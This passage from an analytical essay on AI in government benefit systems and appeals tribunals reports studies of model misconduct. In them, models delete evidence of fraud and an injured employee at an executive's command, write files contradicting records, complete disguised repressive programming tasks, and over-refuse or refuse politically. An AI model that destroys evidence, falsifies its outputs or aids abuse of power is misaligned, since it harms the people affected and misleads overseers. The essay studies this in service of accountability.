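Software can check some of these letters. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) presents a system that compares an agency's explanation with the legal rules and the facts of the case, using published appeal decisions from California. This check could catch a letter that applies the wrong income limit, but it could not establish whether a legally valid reason given in a letter was the actual reason for the refusal.

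These studies did not test whether people appeal less often after a well-written refusal. An agency could find out by randomly sending each person one of two versions of its refusal letter and reviewing a sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

### Fewer people who can object

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who obey the law without constant coercion. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive, and they connect it to the spread of public education and political rights. States that live on oil revenue tend to need their citizens less and to be less accountable to them.

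AI could reduce the state's dependence on its people. If machines produce most of the wealth, the state can tax their output instead of people's wages. If machines also do the work of officials and police, fewer people can question or refuse an order. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each agency has its own reasons to adopt cheap, consistent software that follows instructions. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the state does.

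*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. This criticism is fair, because a state that served its people badly enough might also lose the stability that such progress requires.

The state already depends very little on benefit claimants and asylum seekers. Many are out of work, ill or foreign, and pay little tax. Their treatment in the Dutch and Australian scandals suggests what can happen to people with little leverage over the state, even in a democracy. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would put many more people in the same position.

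Their point about officials applies more directly. Robodebt's staff and lawyers had no veto, since managers ignored their warnings. But one worker told a journalist what was wrong, and the inquiries could later question the others under oath. With fewer people handling files, fewer would know about a fault. Officials can also cause harm. At DUO, staff widened the disparities in the risk scores, so replacing staff would remove some bad judgement too.

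An AI agent, meaning a language model that can open files and take other actions, might report problems in their place. For *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four simulated public-service workplaces, including a hospital and a city budget office. The records contained problems that staff could have dealt with, such as overdue reviews and groups who were not getting their share. They told the model only to look at the files and see what needed doing. The model mentioned at least one problem in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%.

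Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception. It worked on a problem in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. Most of the ten models tested were small or old, so current models would probably act more often. But an AI agent's warning goes to the agency that runs it, and managers who ignored emails from their own staff could also ignore a logged warning.

### Rules that change overnight

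Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to let governments "deploy new regulations almost instantly". Agencies used to spend months rewriting manuals and retraining staff before a new policy reached claimants, and during that time somebody might point out a mistake. With a language model, an official can add a sentence to the prompt, the instructions the model receives with every case. A sentence telling the model to treat missing documents as a sign of dishonesty could affect every claimant the next morning. The Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt for its asylum summaries, so outsiders could not see such a change.

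Ordinary software already allows this, as Robodebt's single formula did. DEWR's jobseeker system had the opposite fault, because the software stayed the same after parliament changed the law. If an agency can change a system overnight, it can also correct it that quickly once somebody with authority decides to.

The speed matters most when nobody outside the agency knows that the rule has changed. An agency could publish a prompt in advance, as Missouri did with its home-care formula, and test each change on a small share of cases before applying it to the rest.

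### Fewer errors and better records

The strongest argument for using capable AI inside an agency is that it could prevent errors, so that many people would never need a decision corrected. From October 2027, American states whose overpayments and underpayments of food stamps (SNAP) reach 6% of total benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost, which gives them a strong reason to catch errors before the money goes out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated how a language model could help catch these errors.

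The model would compare the documents in each file with the caseworker's entries and with the state's written instructions. It would flag each mismatch for an experienced official. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the model would find 80% of the errors visible in the file, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that an official could check a flag in five minutes.

Of the 27 states (counting Washington, DC) that started at or above the limit, AI flags alone brought 19 below it, and flags combined with risk scores brought 26. Risk scores alone brought 25 below it, but typically at about seven times the cost. No model can find a job in the file if the applicant never mentioned it, so the flags miss these cases.

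These results depend on the assumptions, and Chohlas-Wood calls the real accuracy an open question. Even a perfect version would miss two kinds of harm to claimants. It would check only whether caseworkers had followed the state's instructions, so it would approve cases in which they had correctly followed unlawful instructions, such as the use of income averaging in Robodebt. DEWR had the same problem when it tested its software against its own outdated business rules.

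The 6% limit counts only payments to people who receive the benefit, so it also leaves out people whom the state wrongly refuses. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food stamp refusals are incorrect. Some of those people may have been ineligible anyway, if the agency's only mistake was procedural. Better checks on refusals could still help claimants a great deal, but the new law gives states no financial reason to make them.

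Another possible benefit is a complete record, which the Dutch tax authority lacked when it had to compensate parents. Software can store every document it received, the instructions in force that day and the text it produced. In Colorado, the researchers could see how many seconds each decision took and how much examiners had edited the drafts. An investigator could use such a log to tell whether officials had read what they signed.

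A good record would also help with scattered errors. In the earlier example, 950 wrong decisions stood because the people affected had not appealed. Suppose the agency ran all 100,000 stored cases through a second model that found 80% of these errors and wrongly questioned 2% of the correct decisions. It would flag 760 wrong decisions and 1,980 correct ones. If an official needed half an hour for each, the review would take 1,370 hours, or about 37 weeks for one person. That is much less work than 950 appeals, though a second model that tended to make the same mistakes as the first would find far fewer errors.

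The agency would have to want to find its errors, or someone would have to make it look for them. Asylum applicants in Britain cannot see the summaries of their interviews. Alsherif and Deen write that neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms, and that the Home Office has not published its assessments of their effects on equality and data protection. A record helps correct errors much less if only the agency can read it than if a court or auditor can demand it.

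### Do models refuse unlawful instructions?

Software that refused unlawful orders could replace some of the resistance that human staff now provide. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested this with an invented bank. The model's job was to monitor employees' messages, protect the bank's profits and obey its chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud and, after meeting the chief executive, was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then asked the model to delete everything the employee had written that day.

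Across 160 runs with 16 models, the model deleted the messages in 105 (66%). Seven models deleted them every time, while two versions of Claude and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs, while OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 deleted the evidence in all ten. Newer models were not always better, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied in nine of its ten runs. All the runs used a single scenario, and some models may have detected that it was a test.

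The harm in an unlawful eligibility rule is rarely obvious. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 tasks that would help a government or company abuse its power. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with almost 80%. When Hall disguised the requests as routine programming jobs in software with an openly repressive purpose, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a database that scored citizens' behaviour.

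A model would have received Robodebt as a programming job of this kind. The instruction to divide a year's income by 26 doesn't look suspicious, and someone would have to compare it with the Social Security Act to see that it was unlawful. A capable model given the Act and a description of the scheme could probably have found the problem, as the department's lawyers did in 2014. Asking a model whether a rule is lawful therefore seems more promising than hoping it will refuse unprompted, although officials who stop their own lawyers from finishing an opinion are unlikely to ask.

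*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break EU law while carrying out ordinary requests, a situation closer to that of a benefits office. It found that current training methods do not make agents as legally reliable as they need to be. It does not yet cover tasks with several steps.

Models may also defer to rules too readily to check bad ones. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, although in most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule. This suggests that a model can recognise a bad rule and still defer to it. The people asking were subject to the rules rather than in charge of them, so the result does not show how a model would respond to an official.

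A model's refusals can even protect a government from its citizens. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about another country. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* reports that models refused 34% of requests for material critical of governments that restrict speech, compared with 14% for governments that do not.

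Whoever trains or chooses a model largely decides what it will refuse. An agency that wanted obedience could switch to a more compliant model, which would be much easier than replacing thousands of officials.

### Should software be able to say no to a government?

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its AI model Claude to have, makes much the same observation as Kulveit and colleagues. People trying to seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such attempts, even if Anthropic asks.

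Claude is supposed to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and a free press can hold the people involved to account, and whether they are acting openly. Robodebt does badly on openness, because officials concealed the legal problem from Cabinet, but better on accountability, because courts and voters could still act. Recovering welfare debts is much less extreme than a coup, however, and the document leaves most such cases to Claude's judgement, so nobody could predict from the text whether Claude would have helped to build Robodebt.

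The main objection is that nobody elected Anthropic. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published in California Law Review, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that publishing values does not give a company democratic authority to impose them. In 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for an AI constitution, and the result overlapped with the company's own by only about half. Lawfare adds that a constitution normally limits rulers to protect the people they rule, whereas Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution mainly for Claude to read.

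Governments have begun to resist such limits. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, calling the designation retaliatory and unlawful. Abiri notes that these limits came from a contract, since Claude's constitution does not necessarily apply to Anthropic's military models. According to press accounts Abiri cites, the military was still using Claude in March, after a government-wide ban, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove.

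The objection is strong when a model refuses to carry out a lawful policy that its developer dislikes. Hall notes that the same request can be part of ordinary administration or repression, depending on circumstances not included in the information the model is given. The objection is weaker when the instruction is unlawful, because a minister has no democratic authority to do what parliament has forbidden. For example, a model that refused to average incomes for Robodebt would have been upholding the Social Security Act.

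But somebody has to decide what the law means. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so a model that refused to apply it in 2015 would have defied the court. It would also have refused in every case at once. A colleague can take over the file when one official wrongly refuses an order, but a model that misreads a statute may leave 100,000 families unpaid.

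Hall proposes training models to recognise what they are helping to build, and letting laws, contracts and regulators determine what should follow. For an eligibility system, parliament could require the software to record any serious legal doubt and send it to an ombudsman or auditor as well as to the agency. The model would keep processing lawful payments, and a person with public authority would decide whether to stop the rest. Such a requirement would have brought the 2014 warning about Robodebt to the Ombudsman before the scheme began, but it might not have led to a better outcome. The Ombudsman's office eventually received that warning and accepted the department's assurances anyway.

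## More capable AI in the hands of claimants and watchdogs

People who challenge an agency can use much the same language models as the agency. Somebody who has lost a benefit can show a chatbot the refusal letter, ask whether the decision looks wrong and get a draft appeal the same evening. This could ease all the burdens that Herd and Moynihan describe, from learning the rules to worrying about taking on the state alone.

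It is much less clear whether more people get wrong decisions overturned as a result. The Nuffield Foundation, a British research funder, says in *AI and justice* (2026) that AI is spreading through the justice system faster than independent evidence is growing about its effects on the people the system serves.

### Trials with lawyers and law students

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They graded the work without knowing which students had used GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

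Speed alone is valuable to a legal aid office that turns people away. Law360's *Study sees promise for gen AI tools in closing justice gap* describes a pilot in which 91 people working in American legal aid tried AI tools. Ninety per cent said they became more productive, and a quarter put the gain at medium to high. These were the participants' own estimates, and the pilot had no comparison group working without AI. The Colorado unemployment trial showed that users' impressions of such tools can be misleading.

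Other projects build tools for a single kind of document. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Demand Letter AI* (2025) presents a prototype that students developed with a California legal aid office. The office spent so long drafting letters about housing adjustments for disabled people that other work was delayed. The project produced plans for a pilot, so it doesn't show whether the letters get people what they ask for.

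### Lawsuits without lawyers

The best figures on people without lawyers come from American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer, but by the 2025 financial year the share had reached 16.8%. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought about 39,200 cases that year, nearly twice the earlier average, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly.

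Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused this, since everyone got access to the models at the same time, which left no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests other causes. Filings had begun to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Household debt was also growing, and in 2025 the federal government cut back its own enforcement of consumer and civil rights law. The debt explanation is weak, because people who fall behind on their debts mostly get sued, while the increase came from people who were suing. The federal cutback is a better explanation for the jump in 2025, but not for the growth in the two years before it.

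*The New Pro Se* (2026) looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints written by people without lawyers. It flagged 13.9% of those filed without a standard form since AI tools became available. Shah and Levy's figures imply that about 31% of the cases involving people without lawyers from 2023 to 2025 were in excess of the earlier average. AI would therefore account for less than half of the increase, unless the detection method missed many AI-drafted complaints or people used chatbots for advice and wrote the complaints themselves. Both are plausible, and the Georgetown critique points out that detectors often miss paraphrased text.

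More lawsuits have not clearly meant more success. The flagged complaints in *The New Pro Se* succeeded no more often than others, and judges were more likely to dismiss them. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it was still "very, very, very rare" for someone without a lawyer to win. The Georgetown critique interprets Shah and Levy's data more favourably, saying that people without lawyers now lose slightly less often and settle slightly more. The flagged complaints came disproportionately from people suing for the first time, some of whom may have had weak cases they would not otherwise have brought. If so, the higher dismissal rate does not mean that AI made anyone's case worse.

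The federal figures are only indirect evidence about benefit claimants. Shah and Levy group reviews of Social Security disability decisions with other complex case types, and the share of people without lawyers barely changed across the group as a whole. The share could still have changed in disability cases, and most benefit disputes never reach a federal court.

### Tribunals under strain

The legal scholar Janina Boughey writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. The most detailed official figures come from Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes between workers and employers. It does not review benefit decisions, but many of its applicants have just lost their income and have no lawyer.

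The Fair Work Commission used to receive 30,000 to 31,000 applications a year, its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, told lawyers in a talk covered by QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026). The number rose to about 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 in 2024–25. The commission received 44,039 in the first ten months of 2025–26, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026). At that rate, it would receive about 53,000 over the full year.

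Hatcher has said that AI is the main cause of the rise in claims, calling this "the only reasonable inference". Tomlinson and Meers reply in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (2026) that it is not yet clear how far AI is responsible, since changes in law or procedure can also increase claims. They add that a surge may reveal how many people were previously unable to use the system.

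The commission hired consultants to investigate. HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* reports that about 40% of the 408 applicants they surveyed said they had used AI. If the same was true of everyone who applied in 2025–26, about 21,000 applicants used it. Applications rose by about 22,000 over the old level, so AI could explain the whole increase only if almost none of these people would have applied without it. It probably explains a large part. Members of the commission saw signs of AI use, from one side or both, in 50% to 75% of their cases, so some applicants may not have admitted using it.

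The consultants found that careful users checked what the tool wrote and asked it to argue against their case. Those who depended on it were more likely to bring weak claims and expect too much money, and some cited invented cases. About 60% of AI users used free versions, so many may not have had the most capable models.

Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* describes two cases decided in August 2026. A casual lecturer used AI to help prepare his case and won recognition as a permanent part-time employee. A former supermarket worker lost because his employer had dismissed him three days before he qualified to claim. His AI-drafted submissions relied on the wrong date, and he continued despite repeated warnings from the commission, which ordered him to pay A$1,230 of the employer's costs.

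The problem of invented cases extends beyond people who represent themselves. CFLP's *GenAI Fake Law and Fallout Report* (2025) collected Australian proceedings in which the official record noted suspected or confirmed use or misuse of AI. Self-represented people accounted for over 78% of these proceedings, and lawyers and others such as expert witnesses accounted for the rest.

The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* also mentions similar pressure on New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority. In *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, Loc (2026) reports that complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024, and lists AI as one cause alongside new housing law.

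An English court that hears challenges to public bodies recorded a 35% rise in such cases in one year and a similar rise the year before, or about 80% over the two years. 2 Hare Court (2026), a group of barristers, thinks the rise is connected to AI. Delays at the court could affect many more people than the litigants, because charities use such cases to challenge whole systems, as one did with Britain's visa streaming tool.

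### How a queue affects correction

Suppose a tribunal settles 1,000 appeals a month and has no backlog. If AI raises the number of new appeals to 1,600 a month, the queue grows by 600 a month. After a year, 7,200 appeals are waiting and a new one waits more than seven months. After two years, the wait is over 14 months.

The Fair Work Commission has avoided anything this bad, but it is falling behind. Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission* reports that the commission issued 85% of its reserved decisions within 12 weeks, short of its 90% target.

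A surge in appeals can also reduce the number of wrong decisions that a tribunal corrects. Suppose half of the original appeals were justified, but only 40% are once AI makes appealing easier. A tribunal that decides every case correctly and takes them in order of arrival would then correct 40 wrong decisions for every 100 cases it hears, down from 50.

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
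| Appeals received | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Justified appeals received | 500 | 640 |
| Appeals settled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 500 | 400 |

More wronged people appeal, but the tribunal helps fewer of them each month because it spends more of its time on weak cases. It would have to settle 1,250 appeals a month to correct as many wrong decisions as before. If the new appeals were as strong as the old ones, it would still correct 500 a month, but another 300 justified appeals would join the queue each month. How much the wait matters depends on whether the agency keeps paying the claimant during the appeal.

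### More members, AI triage or narrower rights

The government could appoint more tribunal members. In the example, it would need 60% more members to stop the queue from growing. To clear the first year's backlog within another year, it would need enough members to settle 2,200 appeals a month. This response keeps everyone's right to a hearing, but the government both pays for it and loses the appeals. The Fair Work Commission has had to handle its extra cases under budget constraints.

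Triage software costs less. The Law Gazette reports that a working group of Britain's Administrative Justice Council has backed tools that check whether a case is eligible, point out missing evidence and suggest a type of hearing. If 400 of the 1,600 monthly appeals are ineligible and the software lets staff deal with them in a tenth of the usual time, the remaining work equals 1,240 ordinary appeals. With capacity for 1,000, the queue still grows by 240 a month.

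If the software also rejects 5% of the eligible appeals by mistake, 60 people a month will be wrongly denied a hearing. The body that is supposed to correct false positives would then be using another eligibility system that produces them. A tool that only shows people what is missing from their appeal would be much safer.

The Fair Work Commission is trying a version of this with people. In suitable cases, specialist staff aim to contact both sides within 14 days and try to settle the dispute informally. The commission reports that many cases end quickly this way, but that does not show whether people with good claims give up too early. It is also considering an AI voice agent for its helpline. By contrast, in the *President's speech*, the head of the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal in the Robodebt cases, explained a decision not to knowingly use AI for any purpose.

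In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel (2025) writes that courts have historically coped with booms in litigation by narrowing people's rights, and argues that they should use AI to handle more cases instead. A fee or a shorter deadline could cut the 1,600 appeals back to 1,000 and stop the queue at once. But if it deterred everyone equally, 240 justified appeals a month would disappear, and statistics on waiting times would not show the loss. Such barriers may also deter some people more than others, because a person's ability to pay a fee or meet a deadline is a poor indicator of the strength of her case.

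Requiring some effort from claimants can still be useful. Slaw's *Push Button Access to Justice* describes British employment tribunals inundated with applications for interim relief, which prompted new guidance. A form that asked for the date of dismissal and calculated the period of service might have shown the supermarket worker his mistake without discouraging anyone with a valid claim.

So far, the Fair Work Commission has regulated how people use AI. Its *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026) announced that, from 20 October 2026, anyone who prepares a document with AI must disclose this and check that the document is correct. The commission may disregard documents that break these rules. In June, Shannon and Rothfield's *Drowning in dismissal claims* (2026) already discussed whether a new workplace bill could reduce the number of claims.

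The agency whose decisions people are appealing could do more than the tribunal to shorten the queue. If 700 of the 1,600 monthly appeals concerned the same faulty formula, dropping the formula would leave 900 appeals a month, and the queue would begin to shrink. But somebody would first have to notice that the 700 appeals had a common cause.

### Finding a pattern in rulings and complaints

The Nuffield Foundation's *AI for Administrative Justice* (2024) argues that agencies could learn from appeals and complaints, but often repeat the same errors and leave tribunals to deal with them. A language model could help an ombudsman, auditor or journalist find these errors.

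1. The model reads each ruling and fills in a form: which benefit it concerned, how the agency calculated the amount, which legal provision applied and why the decision failed.
2. Ordinary software counts the reasons and shows which of them are becoming more common.
3. People read every ruling in a suspicious group, and a random sample of the others to see what the model missed.

Suppose a tribunal issues 13,000 rulings a year, of which 150 concern the same unlawful method. The model finds 90% of these and wrongly selects 1% of the rest, so it selects about 264 rulings. At 15 minutes each, one person could read them in 66 hours, or less than two weeks. Reading all 13,000 would take that person well over a year.

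Complaints can reveal other faults. For example, a model could have compared the dates in Australian jobseekers' letters with the legal deadline and found that the system was cancelling some payments too early. But it could not have found that officers were skipping a legal step, because claimants did not know about the step and so could not complain.

AI-written complaints could make such searches less reliable. If thousands of people use the same chatbot, their letters may contain the same legal argument even though different things happened to them. Investigators should therefore group complaints by facts they can check, such as dates and amounts, rather than by wording.

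### The unread Robodebt rulings

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the appeals branch at Human Services, told the Royal Commission that her staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. The New Daily reports that the branch had 400 people, or about one person for every 33 decisions, so it could have read them all if it had made this a priority. It would still have been hard for anyone to see a pattern when each person had read a different few dozen. An AI model could have read all the decisions and looked for patterns across them.

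More capable AI would first have needed access to the rulings. The department had them, but most were unpublished, so a journalist with an excellent model would have found nothing.

The model would also have needed instructions to record why the tribunal rejected each debt, and to distinguish members who had ruled on the legality of income averaging from those who had accepted it without considering the law. A count of wins and losses would have shown that the department was losing many debt cases, but the department could have blamed those losses on poor paperwork.

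Somebody would then have had to act on the tool's findings. Inside Human Services, the tool would have added little, because summaries of the key rulings had already reached the chief counsel in 2017. She could have advised the department to either stop averaging or appeal, and the secretary or the minister could have ordered it to stop. Bundy said she had "made the assumption these things had been resolved". These people could have set aside a model's report too.

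The same report could have made more difference outside the department. Dozens of rulings against averaging would have given the Ombudsman an independent reason to doubt the department's assurances, at least by 2018, when the office raised the question of legality again. Victoria Legal Aid could have used the rulings to prepare a test case, perhaps one or two years before it sued in 2019. A court could then have declared the debts invalid, which neither the lawyers nor the Ombudsman could do.

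### Access and authority

More capable models make it easier to notice and prove an error, but they do not give anyone the agency's data or the power to stop the agency. To give people access, Stewart proposes a right to test a system by changing the inputs and seeing whether the result changes. People could do this before they sue and without learning how the system works inside, but licensed representatives would run the tests where the risks are high.

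Such a right would have quickly exposed the flaw in Robodebt. A claimant could have entered A$26,000 earned evenly over a year, then the same sum earned in six months, and seen that the system calculated the same debt for both because it averaged income over the year. An AI agent could run thousands of these tests and look for other faults. Agencies would object that fraudsters could use the tests to learn what triggers a check. That objection is serious for a risk score but weak for a calculator that applies a published law.

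Testing a system's output would not show outsiders internal legal advice or how officials had treated other people. They need freedom of information law for that, and the bodies that enforce it can be overloaded too. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Commissioner warns of FOI risk following 83% rise in appeals* describes a risk to enforcement, whatever the cause of the rise. Giving an auditor regular access would avoid some of the delay. Publishing only the legally important rulings, as the Royal Commission recommended, could miss a pattern across hundreds of rulings that each look unimportant. The tribunal could give an auditor all its rulings under confidentiality rules, much as the Dutch statistics office linked students' records without revealing individuals' origins.

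Parliament could also attach a consequence to the auditor's findings. For example, it could require an agency that had lost 20 appeals on the same legal ground to either appeal to a court within three months or suspend the practice. Human Services lost hundreds of cases over averaging, so it would probably have faced that choice well before 2019. An agency could try to stay below the limit by cancelling a debt whenever a claimant appealed, as Human Services did when Madeleine Masterton sued, so the auditor would have to count these cancelled debts as well as lost cases.
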